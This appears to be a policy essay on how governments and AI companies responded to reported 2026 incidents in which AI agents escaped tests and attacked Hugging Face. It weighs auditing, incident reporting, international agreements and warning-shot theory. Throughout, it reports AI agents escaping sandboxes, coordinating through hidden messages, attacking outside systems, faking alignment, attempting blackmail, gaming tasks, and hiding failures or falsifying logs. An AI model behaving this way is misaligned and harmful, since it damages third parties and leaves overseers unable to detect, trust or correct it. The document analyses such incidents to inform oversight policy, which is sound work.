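The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published dates that the task force had agreed with the six companies, and it now listed SpaceX, the owner of xAI, as the sixth. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee, but the auditors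 have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also doesn't say who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and still keep its promise. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, publish their methods and have their own work reviewed. Her objection is sound, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules that exclude less qualified competitors.

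Economists found no clear effect on emissions or accidents from the compulsory audits in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which mostly checked whether a company had a management system. An auditor could likewise confirm that an AI company has a monitoring team without testing whether an agent can get past that team. Some newer audits include technical tests. Desai cites one from two American bodies that combines a standard security audit with tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

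American nuclear companies let staff from other companies inspect their plants, but most had regional monopolies. AI developers compete directly and would be reluctant to show a rival's engineers an unreleased model. Hiring an auditor avoids this problem, though the auditor then depends on the developer for its fee.

### European investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American measure since the breaches carries a comparable penalty.

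Whether the law covers these breaches is less clear. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, but some lawyers argue that an exemption for research excludes such tests from the Act. The attack on Hugging Face also happened about three weeks before the Commission's new powers began, which may complicate a fine.

The two companies facing investigation are also the ones that have published the most about their own breaches. A developer that never searched its records has given the Commission much less to ask about. Arnold and Llerena likewise argued in July that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny to companies that cooperate than to those that keep quiet.

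### Calls to slow down

The measures so far concern how companies test and monitor their models. Some people in the industry also want to control how fast the models improve. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research.

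In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

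A delay helps only if someone uses it to look for faults. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another 60 days before they attacked Hugging Face, and staff saw several signs of trouble during that time. The proposed evaluators might therefore matter more than the delay.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Large companies can gain from expensive rules. If the required tests cost $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October, has an obvious interest in hindering new competitors.

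That is a good argument for exempting small developers, or charging them less, but a weaker argument against having a law. The power to block training would apply to Anthropic's own models, and a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to propose that. Self-interest also drove nuclear companies to set up INPO, their inspection body, and unplanned outages still fell. The risk of capture is at least as great under the accord, because the companies that signed it agreed to meet regularly to set the standards and will choose their own auditors.

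### Compared with nuclear power and aviation

| Regime | Compulsory reports | Independent investigation | Lessons sent to all | Penalty for laggards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air accidents | Yes | Yes | Yes, in public reports | Aircraft can't fly without an ordered repair |
| American nuclear plants | Yes | Yes, by INPO and the regulator | Yes, to all operators | Poor ratings, higher premiums, shutdown orders |
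| State AI laws | Only for a few kinds of incident | No | Yearly summary in California | Fines for failing to report |
| EU AI Act | For serious harm | Possible but not required | No | Fines, limits on sale |
| White House accord | No | Auditor chosen by the company | Meetings about standards | None |
| Federal incident practices | No | No | No, reports go to three agencies | None |

The AI rules are weakest at making one company act on another's incident. INPO's inspectors check whether a nuclear plant has acted on reports of problems at other plants, and an airworthiness directive covers every aircraft of the same type. But when OpenAI announced that agents had escaped through a shared software service, no official in the United States could order other developers to check their own systems. A European fine would punish a company for failing to report or for unsafe practices, but it would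 not specify what other companies should fix.

Lawsuits might supply some of the missing pressure. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the attack. The plaintiffs claim that the company broke a state law against unauthorised computer access and can't avoid liability by arguing that its agents acted on their own. If the claim succeeds, other developers would have a strong reason to secure their tests, because they can hardly say they had no warning after July 2026. But a case can take years, and lawyers may meanwhile advise companies to write down as little as possible.

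### GovAI's proposals

GovAI made seven recommendations in September, two months after the attack. Companies would have to report incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and investigators would have more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever was running it. Governments would try out a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. Companies would have to plan repairs, officials would check that they had made them, and the whole industry would receive the lessons.

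Reporting during testing matters because earlier proposals could have missed the Hugging Face attack. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared AI with nuclear power and aviation and called for compulsory reports, but only after *deployment*, when a developer puts a model into use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

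In 2024, before the breaches, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, supported by compulsory reports from companies and voluntary ones from anyone else. Such an agency could have had the same access to OpenAI's records as METR and Redwood, the two groups that OpenAI invited in, without needing the company's permission. It could also have examined the planned repairs, which those two groups did not do.

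Trump said at the White House that AI models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into". The people who understand them best mostly work for the developers. Air accident investigators deal with a similar problem by bringing in advisers from the manufacturer while keeping control of the investigation. METR and Redwood, though outsiders, found out a good deal about why the agents had attacked.

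Officials could also receive more near-miss reports than they can analyse. Anthropic searched millions of flagged records and counted only four incidents. The FAA had plenty of reports about close calls near Washington's Reagan airport and failed to recognise the danger. A reporting rule therefore needs a sensible definition of what to report and enough staff to look for patterns. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send less urgent reports in periodic batches, and that a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later.

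Hoefer points out that a report explaining what failed and what engineers knew is useful to other developers, but also to a plaintiff or prosecutor. This legal risk can discourage a company from searching its records at all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the records contain a breach, and that finding and reporting it would cost the company $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the company doesn't search, there is a 10% chance that somebody else discovers any breach, which would cost $200 million. The expected cost is then $15 million if the company searches (0.3 × 50) and $6 million if it doesn't (0.3 × 0.1 × 200).

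A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $10 million would make searching the cheaper choice, at $3 million. Better tracing of agents could also make searching cheaper than not looking, without any leniency, because the expected cost of not looking would rise to $20 million if outsiders discovered one breach in three.

A safe harbour could protect a careless company from the people it harmed. Aviation limits that risk by excluding crimes and accidents from its waiver for pilots. An AI version could protect companies from fines while leaving victims free to sue, though the risk of lawsuits would still give companies a reason to keep quiet.

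Governments also have to decide who should receive the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, discusses the difference between agencies that regulate and agencies that don't. Pilots confided in NASA because it couldn't punish them, but it also couldn't make anyone act on their reports. NIST is in a similar position because it sets standards but can't punish AI developers.

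Some critics doubt that nuclear power is a useful model for AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear power. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, involves many private developers and changes quickly. Experts also disagree more about AI's risks than about nuclear risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which policies won't transfer.

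The differences between nuclear power and AI matter more for some of GovAI's proposals than for others. A reactor can't be copied, so a regulator always knows which plants need a repair. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, no investigator can recall it or be sure who is running it, so tracing agents is both important and difficult. But a developer that tests a model on its own computers knows where the model is and can keep the logs, so compulsory reports and investigations are much more practical in that case.

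National borders would still limit who learns from an incident. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries, but only under agreements that protect its confidentiality. By July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. A Chinese developer's report goes to Chinese officials, and no American or European rule would bring it to developers elsewhere.

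## Whether non-fatal AI warnings could produce lasting caution

Early writers on AI safety mostly expected no useful warning before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early theorists of AI risk, with the view that the situation would go quickly from seeming fine to being beyond recovery. That view is harder to hold now that AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked outsiders while people could still shut them down. It is much less clear whether such warnings can make developers and governments careful for long.

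A real incident could produce lasting caution by making an abstract danger concrete. Many people find an AI catastrophe too much like science fiction to act on, but an incident has a date, a victim and a cause that someone can investigate. American nuclear companies had good reasons to share warnings before Three Mile Island, but only began to do so properly afterwards. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, an online discussion from before the breaches, one contributor predicted that AI employees would embezzle money and AI assistants would threaten their users, and that such events would convince most people that there was a serious problem.

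The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when people can't deny a problem, someone has a workable solution, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. A warning makes the problem undeniable but doesn't provide a solution or make the politics favourable.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests that warnings are more likely to lead to international agreements under five conditions:

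- A trusted institution with technical expertise already exists.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments have compatible interests.
- A solution is ready.

The ozone hole is the most encouraging case, because governments acted before the worst harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The industry fought off regulation for a decade. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme already had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes it could sell. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting chemicals relative to 1990 levels.

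COVID-19 did far more harm and led to a weaker agreement. The World Health Organization already existed and the virus spread worldwide, but governments disagreed about the virus's origin, and the United States and China distrusted each other. The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate. Governments adopted it in 2025 without the United States, and it has no direct powers of enforcement.

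The AI breaches of 2026 clearly meet only one of the five conditions. The companies traced the attacks to their own models, so the cause was much less disputed than the origin of COVID-19. But there is no AI equivalent of the IAEA, the harm was small, and the American and Chinese governments see each other as rivals. Companies know how to build stronger sandboxes, but not how to make a capable model behave well reliably.

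Four cases can't show which of the five conditions matter, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. The comparison used cases that people often cite in debates about AI, and knowing how a case ended may influence which conditions someone thinks it met. It also counted only international agreements, so Three Mile Island was treated as having achieved nothing, although it led to INPO and a large fall in unplanned outages.

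### The precedent of COVID-19

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, sees the pandemic as a practice run that governments failed. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Restricting it should have been easy after a pandemic, because few researchers do it and no large industry depends on it, but in his view campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI would be much harder to restrict, since companies expect enormous profits from it.

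*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument. It reported that, as of August 2025, gain-of-function research was continuing largely unhindered worldwide, though the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19 is a poor excuse for letting the research continue. The pandemic caused at least 15 million extra deaths, so even a 1% chance that such research was responsible amounts to 150,000 expected deaths.

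Soares's readers replied that COVID-19 is only one example. The American government responded forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments fixed the Year 2000 computer bug in time, and the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. One reader in Britain had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic. Another pointed out that American campaigns for major reforms usually take six to ten years, so 2022 was early to declare failure.

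A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. That is a strong argument against relying on a warning to produce a worldwide ban, but a much weaker one against relying on it to produce a modest measure such as requiring AI incident reports, as governments already do for plane crashes and nuclear accidents.

### Warnings that people ignored

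By 2025, researchers had seen AI models cheat on programming tasks, pretend to share their developers' aims and attempt blackmail in experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug" in their online material. Most of these events happened in artificial settings and did no damage, and each one made the next less newsworthy. Small failures may also be a poor guide to later dangers, because the damage an AI causes would not grow in proportion to its capability.

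*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists more recent events that faded quickly or attracted little attention. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in several attacks. Over the following winter, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page document that its Mythos model had escaped a sandbox and posted on public web pages without being told to.

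The first two events were mainly warnings about people misusing AI. Mythos's escape was much more like the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack had a far bigger effect, perhaps partly because OpenAI announced it prominently and told a clear story. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoned OpenAI's chief executive to a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its evidence. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* called AI employees' open letter about pacing AI research "a major landmark".

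People no longer simply dismiss AI warnings, but they depend heavily on the companies to tell them what happened. A company that has seen how people reacted may disclose less next time.

### Responses that make things worse

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the US Congress sharply increased funding for science and education, and the two countries raced each other into space. An AI incident could have a similar effect if it convinces officials that AI is powerful and that a rival must not get it first. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a terrorist uses AI to make a deadly virus. AI companies might then argue that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

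A disaster can also provoke a response against the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares find some encouragement in this, since officials who had prepared could use a small AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence. But the example is just as good a reason to worry that whoever is best prepared will get their way, whatever caused the disaster.

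In a small-scale example from July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face strengthened both calls to restrict powerful AI models and calls to share them more freely. Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself because the government had made the companies limit what those models could do in cybersecurity, so it used Chinese ones. This led to Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which Platformer considers mostly a lobbying effort for open technology. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

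In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. She concludes that the public has to understand the danger beforehand. One of her readers quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so the same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor bug to another.

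Another reader objected that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study exactly what went wrong, as they do after plane crashes. This is a good reply when engineers already want to fix the fault, but less so when the fix is expensive and a company would rather not pay for it.

### Judging a warning in advance

Some advocates of halting superintelligence have proposed eight tests for whether a warning would succeed. The tests include whether it is likely to happen, early enough to leave time for a response, shocking, sudden and unexpected. They also include whether people would blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and whether a suitable policy would be ready.

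An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking and sudden, but investigators might never discover that AI had helped, and people would want more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to trace to AI, but companies would probably respond by selling AI defences. Technical severity matters less than disruption that people notice. A 2021 ransomware attack that led to petrol shortages in the south-eastern United States became far better known than a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, though this may just be because American commentators pay more attention to events in their own country. Applying these tests, the advocates found it quite plausible that no warning would produce an adequate response.

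An "adequate" response here means one that would prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence, which is a demanding standard. Airlines became much safer through many separate improvements, none of which would have met a comparable standard alone. Advocates of the pessimistic view accept that several warnings and imperfect policies might together be enough. They also left near misses by rogue AI systems for later study, so their pessimism is based on different kinds of events from the attack on Hugging Face.

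### Acting before a disaster

Governments may not need a catastrophe to become cautious about AI. Concern about AI grew quickly in 2026 although the breaches hurt nobody, and job losses could add to the pressure. Politicians also have a personal stake that they lacked in most earlier disasters, since they would die too if an AI killed everyone. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had exploded one. They also agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica and nuclear weapons out of orbit without waiting for a disaster in either place.

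After the Second World War the American and Soviet governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons and said they wanted disarmament, but they failed to agree on the terms and built tens of thousands of warheads. It was easier to agree to keep military bases out of Antarctica and nuclear weapons out of orbit, because nobody was making much money from putting them there. AI is already valuable to companies and armed forces, so fear of it could lead to a race as easily as to a treaty.

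### Failures that stay hidden

Unlike a plane crash, an AI's successful deception of its developers leaves no visible evidence. As models become better at deception, the number of known failures could fall while the true number rises.

A quiet period is hard to interpret if dangerous models can hide their failures. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe one never causes an incident. If a dangerous model has a 90% chance of causing a visible incident within a year, a quiet year raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 91%. If a dangerous model hides its failures so well that the chance is only 20%, the probability rises only to 56%. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly concludes that a lack of incidents while a treaty restricts AI development is only weak evidence that development would be safe without the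 restrictions.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the attack's outside investigators, doubts that another warning as clear will come before it is too late. She argues that future agents could cover their tracks better and that AI companies could paper over the problems.

Soviet officials knew about the 1975 accident near Leningrad and hid it, but an AI developer might not know what its own model has done. Good records can help. Anthropic found its breaches by searching old records, though records are less helpful if the agents can falsify them.

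### Repairs without a diagnosis

In January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to conclude that damaged wiring had probably started the fire, and that pure oxygen, flammable materials and a hatch the crew couldn't open in time had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which train a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing its cause. For example, models were still flattering users excessively in August 2025, months after cases of such flattery linked to psychosis and suicide had made headlines.

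A second Comet airliner crashed after engineers made repairs to the fleet without finding the cause of the first crash. A remaining fault could be harder to detect in a retrained AI model than in a repaired aircraft, because the training might teach the model to misbehave only when nobody is watching.

Investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face partly to impossible tasks and flawed training, problems that developers can fix without understanding everything inside the model. But OpenAI's next model still showed too much unauthorised behaviour, and researchers said in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

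The cause may also lie partly outside the model. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal but, for social, political and economic reasons, didn't act on them. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed. If they are right, a company that fixes its model but keeps rushing its tests has dealt with only part of the problem.

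### New models before new rules

After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, new safety bodies and treaties took from a few months to about ten years to arrive. The longer delays were tolerable because a reactor changes little over decades, so a late rule still applied to most of the reactors that needed it.

AI models change much faster. By about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had built and shelved a more capable model. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicted in August that, by default, capabilities will advance faster than attempts to improve model security.

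AI developers can respond faster than power companies. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests within two days of OpenAI's announcement, while a nuclear plant may need years to build a seawall. Rules can outlast particular models if they are general enough, as a duty to keep records of what agents do might be. But a rule that relies on staff to read and understand those records could fail with a more capable model, even if every company still obeys it.

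### A rival that doesn't slow down

A company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that a warning shot alone won't stop such a race. His model has two players who can each deploy a very powerful AI. The expected gains for the leader and the follower are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

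follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of a safe AI, π the chance that it is safe, S the follower's share of the value, D the loss to each player if it is not safe, and I the cost of building it. Both players suffer the catastrophe, so D appears in both lines and cancels out when they compare leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / (π(1 − 2S)).

Suppose that an AI costs 10 to build and has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case the leader wins a prize V and the follower gets nothing. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe and each player loses 100. Each player then prefers to lead if V exceeds 12.5, because the follower faces the same risk of catastrophe without any chance of the prize. But the leader expects to lose overall unless V exceeds 37.5, so between these two values both players race despite an expected loss. If a warning convinces them that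 they would each lose 150 in a catastrophe, the second threshold rises to 50 but the first stays at 12.5. They still race whenever V exceeds 12.5, and now do so at an expected loss for any V up to 50.

But a warning could also change the players' estimate of how likely the AI is to be safe. If that estimate falls from 80% to 40%, the point where they start to race rises from 12.5 to 25. So even in Tan's model, a warning can slow the race if it shows that failure is more likely, not just that it would be worse. Tan adds that a player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's may speed up.

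The result also depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, which looks at the choice before a race begins. In their model, cooperation between the two sides can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Real competition is also less extreme than a winner-take-all race, since several companies sell advanced models at the same time. OpenAI shelved a model in September despite having competitors.

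Tan thinks a warning could produce lasting caution if it led governments to change the rewards. They could require a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys an AI without a safety certificate, or make the winner share its gains. In the original example, giving the follower 40% of the value would raise the threshold for racing from 12.5 to 62.5, which is also the point at which deployment benefits the two players taken together. Governments would have to agree on this before someone won, and the likely winner would have the least reason to accept.

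### How many disasters a society can survive

If each serious event has a chance q of killing everyone, the chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

In the earlier example, halving the number of reckless actors took two disasters through learning and five through elimination. If each disaster has a 10% chance of destroying a society, the society has an 81% chance of surviving two and a 59% chance of surviving five. Learning therefore raises the chance of survival by 22 percentage points in this example.

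| Chance that each event kills everyone | Survive 1 | Survive 2 | Survive 5 | Survive 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

The 10% is only an illustration, and people disagree widely about the real figure. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, which they think distracts from current harms. One of Elmore's readers put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. If the risk were that low, the number of events would hardly affect humanity's survival, though each could still kill many people.

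The formula assumes a constant risk, but later events would probably involve more capable AI. Learning early is worth more if the danger grows. Suppose the chance of killing everyone is 2% in the first event, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. A society that learns after two events has a 93% chance of surviving them, while one that needs all five has a 40% chance.

The formula also treats the events as independent and assumes that society learns completely after a fixed number of them. But people may learn the wrong lesson or become careful only for a while. Surviving several events might also convince them that the risk was never serious.

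Near misses could improve society's odds of survival. Suppose that five near misses come before the first serious event, and that each has a 20% chance of prompting the changes that would prevent it. The chance that at least one does so is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Suppose also that if they all fail, society needs two serious events to learn and has an 81% chance of surviving. Its overall chance of survival is then about 94%, compared with 81% without the near misses. If AI systems hide four of the five near misses, the overall chance falls to about 85%.
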